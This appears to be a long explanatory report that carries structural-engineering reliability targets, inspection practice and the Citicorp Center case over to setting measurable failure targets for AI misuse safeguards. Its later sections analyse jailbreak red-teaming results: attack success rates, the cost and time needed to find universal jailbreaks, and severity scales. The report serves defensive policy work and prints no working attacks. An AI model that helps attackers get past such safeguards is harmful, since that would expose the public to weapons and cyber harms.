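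Safety also costs more when loads are very uncertain. In the lognormal formula for β, the required ratio of mean resistance to mean load depends on β multiplied by the combined scatter of the two. Raising β from 3.7 to 4.2 takes about 11% more strength if the combined scatter is 0.2, but about 49% more if it is 0.8. JCSS therefore recommends a looser target when the standard deviation of the load or the resistance is more than 40% of its mean, as it is for many earthquake loads and accidents. If both standard deviations are below 10% of their means, a stricter target adds little cost, and JCSS says the designer should adopt it.

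This argument for a looser target depends on cost. A danger does not become more acceptable because it is poorly understood, so an AI developer that knows little about its attackers could use the argument only if better safeguards were also expensive.

### Failures that only impair use

Cost alone can set the target for a serviceability failure, which by definition does not kill or injure anyone. For irreversible failures, such as permanent cracks, JCSS gives three annual targets:

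- 1 in 10 (β = 1.3) if preventing the failure is expensive
- 1 in 20 (β = 1.7) if the cost is normal
- 1 in 100 (β = 2.3) if it is cheap.

The middle value is 5,000 times the usual target for collapse. The worked example shows how the difference can be so large. If repairing a cracked floor costs 0.3% of C, a thousandth of the cost of a collapse, and each tenfold cut in the probability still costs 0.5% of C, the total cost is lowest at a probability of 1 in 100 a year.

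These targets are loose even by the standards of other codes. If each year were independent, an annual probability of 1 in 100 would give a 39% chance of failure over fifty years, compared with about 7% in EN 1990. JCSS calls its values tentative and allows β to vary by about 0.3. It gives no general values for reversible failures, such as a floor that vibrates only when people dance on it. An AI system's false refusals resemble serviceability failures because the system remains safe but is less useful.

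### Limits on risk to life

The cost of a collapse has to include the deaths it causes, but engineers disagree about how to value those deaths in money. JCSS describes one way to avoid the problem, by calculating how much a safety measure costs per life saved and comparing that with the figure for similar measures elsewhere.

*Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) warns that the JCSS targets do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety, because they come from minimising monetary costs. The 2015 reliability standard ISO 2394 therefore combines these targets with minimum reliabilities for protecting life.

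The minimum depends on the *life quality index*, which combines a society's income and life expectancy in a single number. In its simplest form, the index is

L = g^q × e

where g is annual income per person, e is life expectancy, and q reflects how people trade income against free time. A safety measure is worth its cost if it does not lower L. With a typical q of 0.2, a society should be willing to give up about 5% of its income for a 1% increase in life expectancy. Engineers convert this trade-off into an amount that society should be willing to pay to save one life. A designer must keep adding safety as long as each life saved costs less than that amount.

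Suppose a theatre costs $10 million to build, a collapse would kill 100 people, and society is willing to pay $3 million to save a life. As before, each tenfold cut in the probability of collapse costs 0.5% of the construction cost. Here that is $50,000, or $1,500 a year at 3% interest.

Reducing the theatre's annual probability of collapse from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million prevents an average of 0.0009 deaths a year, at about $1.7 million per life saved, and the designer must make this reduction. A further reduction to 1 in 10 million prevents only 0.00009 deaths a year, at about $17 million per life, and is not required. The minimum for the theatre is therefore 1 in a million. If the other losses came to three times the construction cost, a calculation that ignored the deaths would have given a target of 1 in 100,000. For a building where a collapse would kill only five people, the minimum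 would be 1 in 10,000, and the cost calculation would give the stricter target.

This method also applies to existing structures. Schubert (2023), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, uses it to choose safety measures for tunnels and to judge whether an existing bridge is safe enough.

Another approach is to require that risk be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under British safety law, the people responsible must then take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ALARP can therefore demand more than the life quality index. The last cut for the theatre costs between five and six times what society would pay. The designer would have to make that cut if "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times, but not if it meant three times, and the law gives no fixed ratio.

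ALARP also depends on what the designer has thought of. Köhler and Høj point out in *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria* that ALARP implies identifying all the hazards. They treat accepting a risk as a choice among alternatives, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on what else the decision-maker could do.

Comparing costs with lives saved can leave a few people in great danger if protecting them is expensive. Some countries therefore also limit the risk to any one person. In the version that Vrouwenvelder presents, the annual probability of failure, multiplied by the chance that a failure kills the person, must stay below an adjustable factor times 1 in 100,000. If the factor is 1 and a collapse would kill half the occupants, the annual probability of collapse must stay below 1 in 50,000.

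The factor depends on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the risk is. Code writers take some guidance from the risks people accept in other activities. Vrouwenvelder puts the annual risk of death at about 1 in 13,000 for car travel and 1 in 500 for rock climbing. People rarely choose how strong their office is, so the risk of its collapse is less voluntary than the risk of climbing. The limit also depends on how many people a collapse would kill, which is hard to estimate, and it leaves out injuries.

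### Who accepts the risk

Code writers set a building's target β, not the people inside it. A tenant cannot negotiate a higher one, and a passer-by may not know that it exists. The owner pays for extra strength but may never go inside. Code writers say they act for all of these people. According to NIST, they must decide how safe is safe enough "on behalf of society as a whole", and Köhler likewise treats society as the decision-maker.

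Code committees base their authority on representation and consensus. The committee behind the 1980 American load standard included researchers, building code groups, industry, professional organisations and trade associations. According to the National Bureau of Standards report, approval of the standard meant that the parties concerned substantially agreed, that those affected had been able to comment, and that opposing views had been treated fairly. A code gains legal force only when a government adopts it, so elected officials can reject or amend it first.

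This procedure gives the most influence to people who know about a draft and have time to respond. Scholars Strategy Network's *How US Building Codes Do and Should Shape Cities* criticises American code-writing bodies for including many industry representatives but only a few public officials and academics. The usual defence is that manufacturers know their products best.

The committees also have little direct evidence of what the public would accept. The National Academies say that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept, although structural engineers believe that current codes are acceptable in most cases. Society does not normally regulate risks below about 1 in 10 million a year. Calculated failure rates for buildings, bridges and dams range from that level up to 1 in 1,000, so someone has to decide whether most of them are acceptable.

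The 1980 team fixed the load factors but left the final reliability of steel, concrete and timber members to the committees for each material, which had the necessary expertise. In the United States, the steel and concrete rules come from the American Institute of Steel Construction and the American Concrete Institute, two of the bodies that Scholars Strategy Network criticises for their ties to industry.

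## How compliance with structural targets is checked

Officials and inspectors check whether the designer and builder of an ordinary building followed rules that a committee has already calibrated. Nobody measures the building's failure probability, because confirming a target of 1 in 33,000 a year by observation would mean watching tens of thousands of near-identical buildings for years. Engineers rarely even learn the actual stresses in a finished building, as Thoft-Christensen notes.

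### Plans, materials and site visits

Before construction starts, the owner needs a permit, and a local building official reviews the drawings. The International Building Code requires the drawings to state the loads the designer assumed. A reviewer in Baltimore can therefore see whether the designer used the current ground snow load of 60 pounds per square foot or the old 25. The reviewer checks that the designer used the right loads, factors and formulas, and does not need to calculate β. According to Malley's *Peer Review in SE Practice* (2022), Connecticut has for over thirty years also required independent engineers to review many ordinary designs, depending on the building's height, area and use.

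The permit also depends on a plan for inspecting the work. The designer lists the inspections and tests the project needs on the *Statement of Special Inspections*, a form from the ICC, which publishes the building code. The owner, or the designer on the owner's behalf, must then hire an independent agency to carry them out. WABO, Washington State's association of building officials, defines a special inspection as monitoring materials and workmanship critical to the structure to verify that they comply with the approved plans.

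Concrete is a typical case. Under the American Concrete Institute's rules, technicians take samples as the concrete arrives, let them harden for 28 days and crush them to measure their strength. If the designer specified 4,000 pounds per square inch, no test result may be more than 500 below that, and every three consecutive results must average at least 4,000. Results of 3,600, 4,300 and 4,200 pass, because none is below 3,500 and they average 4,033. These tests check one assumption behind β, the strength of the concrete, but not the loads or the designer's arithmetic.

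The code text reproduced in SBCA's *Section 1703 Approvals* requires an inspection agency to be independent of the contractor whose work it inspects. The agency must also give the building official written evidence of its competence. NCSEA's *SI/QA Case Study Using IBC 2021* (2023) includes this step even for a one-storey building. The City of Seattle's *2018 Seattle Building Code* normally requires inspectors to be registered, and it forbids replacing an approved inspector without the official's consent, which makes it harder for a contractor to remove a strict one. For buildings in Risk Category III, a structural engineer must also visit the site to verify that the structure generally follows the design, according to *Part 3*, a STRUCTURE magazine article on special inspections.

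Plan reviewers check the drawings against the code, and inspectors check the building against the drawings. If a plan reviewer misses a mistake in the drawings, an inspector will probably approve work that reproduces it.

Mistakes in the code itself are found mainly through failures and new research. ASCE generally revises or reaffirms its standards every five years. In 2011 a tornado killed 161 people in Joplin, Missouri, and caused nearly $3 billion in damage. About a decade later, ASCE 7 included reliability-based tornado loads for the first time, as *Reliability Bases for Tornado Load Criteria for ASCE Standard 7-22* documents. The snow load factor took even longer to change after Bennett's recalculation.

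### When the engineer must demonstrate reliability

A designer who departs from the usual rules cannot rely on the committee's calibration. Engineers on the American West Coast, for example, often want to build towers taller than ASCE 7 allows for a given structural system. They must then demonstrate for themselves that the design is as reliable as one that follows the rules, and Modern Steel Construction notes that any tests must be extensive enough to show how much the structure's behaviour varies.

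An independent panel reviews this demonstration. Malley describes a typical panel as a practising engineer and an expert on the hazard, usually earthquakes or extreme wind, often joined by an academic who knows the structural system. Panel members must not have conflicts of interest. They should start reviewing during conceptual design, because a disagreement about the basic structure can force a redesign if it emerges later.

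The designers first write down their criteria, including the loads, the exceptions to the code, and the parts of the structure that may yield in an earthquake. Once the panel accepts these criteria, they serve as the code for that one building. The panel then reviews the computer models, the results and the construction drawings, and keeps a log of its comments until the designers have resolved them. It usually finishes with a letter confirming that the design meets its stated intent.

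A favourable result from the computer model is weak evidence by itself. The 2016 edition of ASCE 7 requires at least 11 simulated ground motions at the strength of the maximum considered earthquake, and allows an ordinary building no more than one unacceptable response. If such a response meant collapse and the 11 results were independent, a building with a true collapse probability of 10%, the limit for ordinary buildings, would pass about 70% of the time, and one with a true probability of 20% would pass about 32% of the time. The test also assumes that the model is right, so much depends on whether the panel can find mistakes in it.

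### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

Modern Steel Construction describes ASCE's failure probabilities as the "notional basis" of the load rules. They are useful for comparing designs but do not predict how often real buildings will fail.

The main reason is human error. JCSS controls reliability through target probabilities and a set of assumptions about quality assurance (such as supervision of design and construction), which is meant to prevent gross errors. The targets hold only if those assumptions do. They apply to structures "as designed (not as built)" and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance.

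A gross error is a blunder, such as a missing column or a misplaced decimal point, rather than ordinary variation in loads and strengths. Safety factors protect somewhat against small errors but little against large ones. The beam with a mean resistance of 150 kilonewtons and a mean load of 75 has a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. That probability rises to about 1 in 60 if a mistake lowers the mean resistance by 20%, and to 1 in 2 if a mistake halves it.

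Even rare errors can account for most of the risk of collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound building has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing each year, and that one building in 200 contains an error that raises this to 1 in 100. The average for all buildings is then about 6 in 100,000, and errors account for five-sixths of it. A target ten times stricter would lower the average by only about 15%, whereas catching half of the errors through inspection would lower it by about 42%.

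### Observed collapses and their causes

Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, found that buildings collapse less often than calculations imply, even though the calculations omit human error, which should make the real rate higher. Leaving out earthquakes and floods, they put the worldwide rate of collapse at about 1 in 300,000 buildings a year. The median failure probability in the published calculations they collected was about 1 in 94,000, or 3.2 times as high.

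Proske and Schmid conclude that the calculations are conservative on average, but their comparison is rough. A calculated failure concerns one point in one member, while an observed collapse involves all or part of a building. The 21 publications they used gave probabilities from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion, and the buildings differed in age, country and code. When they included earthquakes and floods, the ratio between the calculated and observed figures ranged from just below 1 to well over 20. Cautious assumptions about strength may also offset, and so hide, the effect of errors by raising the calculated probability.

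Some groups of structures fail more often than their targets allow. Proske and Schmid found high collapse rates in several developing countries, which other researchers often attribute to human error and a lack of training. *Learning from failure* (2022), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, found that American truss bridges had failed at a rate corresponding to a β of 3.1 (a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000), compared with a lifetime target of 3.5 (about 1 in 4,300) in Canadian bridge guidance.

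The targets exclude human error. In their review *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) report that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to it. An earlier article, *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, also attributes most failures, and most of the resulting costs, to errors in planning, design, construction and use.

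*Study of Recent Building Failures in the United States* (2003) surveyed 225 failures from 1989 to 2000, about 63% of them in low-rise buildings, and found a less lopsided mix of causes. The two most frequent groups were external events, such as rain, wind, snow and vehicle impacts, and deficiencies in construction and maintenance. These groups can overlap. A badly built roof that collapses under snow could belong in either, so a percentage for "human error" depends on how the investigator sorts such cases.

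Ren and colleagues also criticise investigations that stop once they have found someone to blame. For example, an engineer may have made the mistake, but it reached the building because there was no money in the budget to check the design.

### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, placed its four supporting columns at the middle of the sides instead of at the corners. Large diagonal braces carry wind loads to these columns.

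LeMessurier had specified welded joints for the braces. The steel contractor offered a $250,000 credit to use bolts instead, and the design team agreed. The team gave the contractor the forces that the bolts had to resist, then reviewed and approved the contractor's detailed drawings. *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro, 2016) describes two problems with those forces.

Wind pulls on a brace while the building's weight compresses it, so the bolts have to resist only the difference. For a column, the steel rules of the time allowed engineers to subtract three-quarters of the weight's effect. LeMessurier's office treated the braces as parts of a truss and subtracted all of it, which he later considered wrong. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight pushes with 75, subtracting all of the weight's effect leaves 25, while the column rule leaves about 44. In the actual building, the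 joints had about half the bolts they needed.

The office had also not closely analysed *quartering winds*, which strike the tower at a corner. LeMessurier calculated that they increased the stress in some braces by 40%. In the example, a wind force of 140 leaves the bolts to carry 65, 160% more than the 25 they were designed for.

No official or inspector found these problems. In May 1978 a bidder on another project objected to the cost of welded joints, which drew attention to the bolts at Citicorp. In June an engineering student, Diane Hartley, calculated higher stresses from quartering winds and asked LeMessurier's firm about them. A junior engineer reassured her, but LeMessurier heard about the question and rechecked the design that July.

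The weakest joint was on the thirtieth floor, and its failure would have brought down the whole tower. LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to break it had "one chance in sixteen in any year" of occurring, according to an excerpt from Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article on Longreads. The estimate fell to 1 in 55 when a damper, a 400-ton concrete block near the top of the tower, was running to reduce the swaying. But the damper needed electricity, which a storm could cut off.

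If such a storm has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one within fifty years is about 96%. ASCE later published a target failure probability of 1 in 1.4 million a year for sudden failures that spread in an ordinary building.

LeMessurier told Citicorp about the danger within days of completing the analysis. Workers then welded two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints, working at night while the offices stayed open by day. Engineers installed emergency generators for the damper and gauges to monitor the stresses, and forecasters reported on the wind four times a day. The city learned of the danger when the repair drawings needed a permit, but the public did not find out until 1995. In its press release, Citicorp mentioned only strengthening some connections, and a senior vice president told the *Wall Street Journal* that the building was in no danger.

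Each routine check relied on a document that had the same flaw as the design. New York's code required designers to consider only winds that struck a face of the building, so a plan reviewer who applied it correctly would not have asked about winds striking the corners. An inspector who counted the bolts would have found as many as the approved drawings showed. An independent panel might have questioned both the wind directions and the number of bolts, especially for such an unusual structure.

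Later research has cast doubt on LeMessurier's estimate. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar tower with modern wind tunnel data and found that corner winds put 20% to 30% less demand on most of the main members than face winds did. Duthinh (2020) concluded that the combinations of wind loads behind the 1978 alarm are too rare to matter in practice. In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh says that if the tower was safe in face winds, it was also safe in corner winds and the strengthening was unnecessary.

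That condition matters because too few bolts would also have weakened the tower in face winds. Park and colleagues did not have the original wind tunnel results or a complete set of blueprints. They chose their own member sizes, left out the neighbouring buildings, and did not analyse the bolted joints. Their work undermines the claim about corner winds but does not show whether the actual joints were strong enough. More than forty years after the repair, engineers still had no agreed failure probability for the tower, one of the most closely studied buildings in the world.

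### Probability arguments in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants ask for a probability argument about the product itself. For large aircraft, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of a failure according to its severity. A catastrophic failure condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

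The number originally came from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

To argue that a design meets the limit, manufacturers break each failure condition into its causes. Engineers take the failure rates of pumps, sensors and wires from tests and service records, then combine them according to how the parts depend on one another. If three independent hydraulic systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. That figure is wrong if a single fire could disable all three, so engineers also look for common causes. The rules separately forbid any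 design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

Software gets no such failure rate because it doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, therefore regulates how developers write and check it. The rules are strictest for the most critical software, whose developers must trace every requirement through to code and tests, test each condition in the program's decisions, and have independent people verify much of the work. The FAA can review this evidence itself or authorise some employees of manufacturers to make findings on its behalf.

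One reason to rely on the process is that testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in twenty years, its backup generators fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and operators then fail to restore cooling in time in 1 of 10. That sequence damages the core once in 200,000 years on average. Engineers add up all the sequences they can identify and, in the United States, commonly compare the total with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. They estimate equipment failure rates from operating records and also estimate operator error, which structural targets leave out. The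 benchmark supplements detailed engineering rules, which a plant must follow even if its total is low.

Nuclear assessors have also tried to quantify software reliability. A report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used three rounds of expert judgement to estimate how many defects remain in a program, based on the quality of its development and testing. British assessors have tested the software of reactor protection systems statistically. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains that such methods treat each use of the software as a random trial with a fixed probability of failure. An attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures would violate that assumption.

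Backup systems that run the same program can also fail together. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) calls diversity, such as using different designs, the primary defence, but warns that it adds complexity and new errors.

AI models are even harder to break into parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network has no comparable components. The paper proposes estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities.

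### Which checks do the auditing

For an ordinary building, the plan reviewer, the testing laboratory and the site inspector check compliance with the rules. Only the code committee works with the failure probability, and it does so for whole classes of structures. This arrangement works fairly well because the rules rest on long experience and because the people checking compliance also catch some of the gross errors that the probability leaves out. Melchers, Brown and Elms (2008), in *Assessing and achieving structural safety*, similarly attribute safety to the processes of designing and building.

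Peer review panels and the aviation and nuclear regulators come closer to auditing the failure probability itself, because they examine the models, data and assumptions behind it. An auditor of AI misuse safeguards would have to work more like them, because no committee has yet calibrated rules for an inspector to apply.

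## Defining a missed harm so that a target can be set

A target for missed harms needs a definition of failure and a unit to count failures in. ASCE defines failure for most loads as a member beginning to yield, and counts it per year. For a misuse safeguard, an authority could set a limit on any of these:

- the share of harmful requests that get through
- the share of determined attackers who succeed
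- the number of universal jailbreaks that people find in a year
- the money or time that it takes to get past the safeguard
- the expected harm per year.

These units can give very different impressions of the same safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, lists results with a competition from November 2026 in which volunteers tried to break AI models. Only 2.8% of their attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. (They had about two dozen models to choose from, so 26% is not the rate for any single model.)

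### Misses per harmful request

Most published tests count missed requests, which are easy to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

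A low miss rate per request gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets through and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.999^n. Structural engineers use the same formula to convert a one-year failure probability into a fifty-year one.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
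| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 5,000 attempts, the safeguard could miss only about 1 request in 500,000. An attacker can automate thousands of requests and make them in far less time than the fifty years a building takes to go through fifty winters.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same prompt 5,000 times may produce the same refusal every time, and someone who learns from each refusal will improve. Gray Swan's participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. In fact, three-quarters of the participants never did, and the rest averaged 133 successes each. Many of those who never succeeded probably gave up early, and some participants were surely less skilled than others.

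The rate per request also leaves out what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose the safeguard misses 1 request in 1,000 and the developer bans an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has about a 1% chance of success, and needs 500 accounts to make 5,000 attempts. Identity checks could make those accounts hard to get. The ban and the checks make the system much safer, but they don't change the rate per request.

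The measured miss rate also depends on the choice of test requests. A safeguard that stops every plainly worded request and half of the disguised ones will miss 5% of a test set that is 90% plain and 10% disguised, but 50% of one that is all disguised. The rate can also depend on the day of the test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

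Finally, one harmful answer may not be enough to do harm. If a project needs twenty answers and each attempt has an independent 2.8% chance of succeeding, the attacker needs about 700 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak that works three times out of four, the attacker needs about 27.

### Counting attackers or jailbreaks

Counting successful attackers avoids several of these problems. A limit of two successes per hundred determined attackers would reflect persistence, learning and account bans. But the result depends on who the attackers are. Gray Swan's participants competed for prizes, and their success rate may poorly predict that of a terrorist group or a lone chemist.

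Another option is to count universal jailbreaks. If the discoverer publishes one, many other people can use it, which makes it a common cause of many failures, like a single event that fills all six floors above a column at once.

However, the number of universal jailbreaks found depends on how hard people look. A developer that pays for reports may learn of more jailbreaks than a competitor that has weaker safeguards but doesn't pay for them. It is also unclear which jailbreaks to count separately. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with ten minor variations of one working jailbreak to a model with ten distinct ones. The raw count is ten for both, but the second model has far more weaknesses to fix.

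### A target for a specified attacker

Structural codes specify the load a designer must assume. Nuclear security has a close equivalent in the *design basis threat*, the attacker that a protection system must be able to defeat. In the United States, the public rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may carry automatic weapons or use a vehicle bomb, and may have help from an insider. The NRC keeps the more detailed specifications secret. Plant operators plan their guards and barriers around this attacker. They don't have to design the plant to withstand an attack by a foreign government.

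A design basis threat does not by itself include an accepted probability of failure. ASCE's earthquake targets do, because they limit the chance of collapse in a specified earthquake. Combining the two ideas gives a possible form for an AI target:

*An attacker with a stated skill, budget and time has at most probability P of getting a stated kind of help.*

For example, an authority might require that a chemistry graduate with $1,000, one month and no experience of jailbreaks have at most a 5% chance of getting usable help with a chemical weapon. The limit would cover the whole attack, however many requests it takes. The authority would also have to say whether the attacker can open new accounts, knows the published jailbreaks, or has the wider access that developers give to vetted users.

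Anything missing from the specification may go unchecked, as the corner winds did at Citicorp Center. An AI developer could meet a target for attackers who write in English but still be vulnerable to attackers who write in other languages.

The target also leaves out how often such attackers appear. If twenty try each year and each has a 5% chance, one will succeed per year on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If only two try each year, one will succeed every ten years on average. A developer can count the accounts it bans, but that count leaves out any attackers it never notices. The 64% figure assumes that attackers work separately. If one publishes a universal jailbreak, the others may all succeed with it.

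Attackers who differ from the one in the specification can account for much of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system faces these attackers each year:

| Attackers | Number per year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Attackers who match the specification | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| A well-funded expert team | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

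The specified attackers account for fewer than half of the 2.1 expected successes, and the expert team could do the most damage. An authority could set separate targets for several kinds of attacker and permit a higher failure probability for the stronger ones. It would still have to decide who is responsible for attackers too strong for any developer to stop. In nuclear security, governments take on that responsibility.

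Attackers also differ from earthquakes in that their number can change when a safeguard is strengthened, whereas strengthening a building has no effect on how many earthquakes occur. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that attackers whom one model refuses will probably try others. A strict target for one model might therefore do little to protect the public if a similar model has weak safeguards.

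### Measuring effort in money

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The team tested four models with the same 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

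| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's experience made a large difference. Against Grok, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A target that specified the attacker's budget but not their skill would therefore be very ambiguous.

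Results also varied by domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so Grok and Gemini had the same estimate there as the other two.

The $14,000 figure (more precisely, $14,200) is a statistical lower bound. If 3 in 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 attempts. Timm and colleagues use this kind of limit on the jailbreak rate to calculate the least an attacker would probably have to spend. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack they tested, which excluded methods that adjust an attack step by step to the model's responses. Those methods are often more powerful, so an attacker who used them might break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less.

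The dollar figures also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyberattacks, FAR.AI's announcement gives a cost of $24 for Grok. The technical report also gives a stricter estimate of $206, which treats near-duplicates as partly the same jailbreak and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. This estimate rises to $954 for an attacker who tests less efficiently. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. Like β, the cost is more reliable for comparisons than as an absolute value.

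A cost can be turned into the probability that a target for a specified attacker would need. If every dollar of random searching has the same chance of success and the average cost is C, an attacker with budget B succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−B/C)

For chemical weapons, the stricter estimates are $102 for Grok and $307 for Gemini. An attacker with $1,000 would have over a 99% chance of success against Grok and about a 96% chance against Gemini. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound of $14,200 implies a chance of at most about 7%. This rough calculation therefore doesn't show that any of the four met the invented 5% target. However, it assumes an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, which the chemistry graduate would not have.

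Timm and colleagues checked whether the models' answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help. Their automated grader missed about 24% of the harmful answers that human reviewers identified, so the real number of universal jailbreaks may be higher. They call a cost below $500 weak and one above $5,000 strong, but they do not derive these limits from an acceptable level of harm, and an organised group could easily afford $5,000.

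The same team proposes a minimum standard, under which a model should resist a defined set of common attacks. It based the standard on defences that some developers already use. This resembles calibration to past practice, but the engineers of 1980 looked for a representative level of safety among existing designs, while FAR.AI used the better-defended models as its reference. The standard does not set a failure probability, and the team warns that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

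### Measuring effort in time

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. The team took about 10 minutes on the first, using an attack that was already public, and more than 7 hours on the second.

Other comparisons showed similar gaps. One model took about 5 hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed to break the latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The team had broken every model it tested. Davies attributes the progress mainly to developers' targeted investment, since in a separate public competition more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

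Seven hours is a large improvement but still a small obstacle, since that much expert time would cost $1,400 at $200 an hour. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it also depends on who is attacking. A newcomer might need weeks where the Institute's team needs hours, and the team develops better methods as safeguards improve. A target stated in hours would therefore mean little unless it also specified the attacker's skill.

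Time has one advantage over money as a unit. The longer an attack takes, the more chances the developer has to notice it and ban the account, which is part of Anthropic's stated strategy against universal jailbreaks. A target could require that an attacker with a specified level of skill needs at least 40 hours to succeed and that the developer usually detects the attempt within 10 hours.

### Which bypasses count as failures

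Some bypasses unlock nothing dangerous, so a target also has to define which kinds of help count as harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing software that exploits a security flaw, are also part of legitimate security testing.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to help defenders.
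- Benign uses include debugging and writing secure code.

Anthropic intends its classifiers to block the first two categories, at least until it can better identify trusted users. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. If one of these requests gets through, the margin was slightly too thin there, but counting it as a missed harm would be misleading.

SecureBio makes a similar distinction in its set of 542 biology prompts, which cover topics it thinks developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and topics for everyone. A full answer about a topic for verified researchers is a missed harm only if it goes to the wrong person, so a tester cannot classify the answer from its text alone.

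Bypasses that do unlock something harmful still vary in seriousness. In July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way to rate flaws in software, and drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

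- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of a jailbreak's scores places it at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

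Capability gain depends on the date, because it is measured against what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

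A moving baseline makes sense if the aim is to limit additional harm, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it is awkward for a target, because a safeguard that fails in March could pass in June without any improvement if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. If two models are equally capable and equally easy to break, each developer could also claim that its own model adds nothing to what the other provides. A structural engineer cannot defend a weak beam in this way, by showing that a neighboring building has a weaker one.

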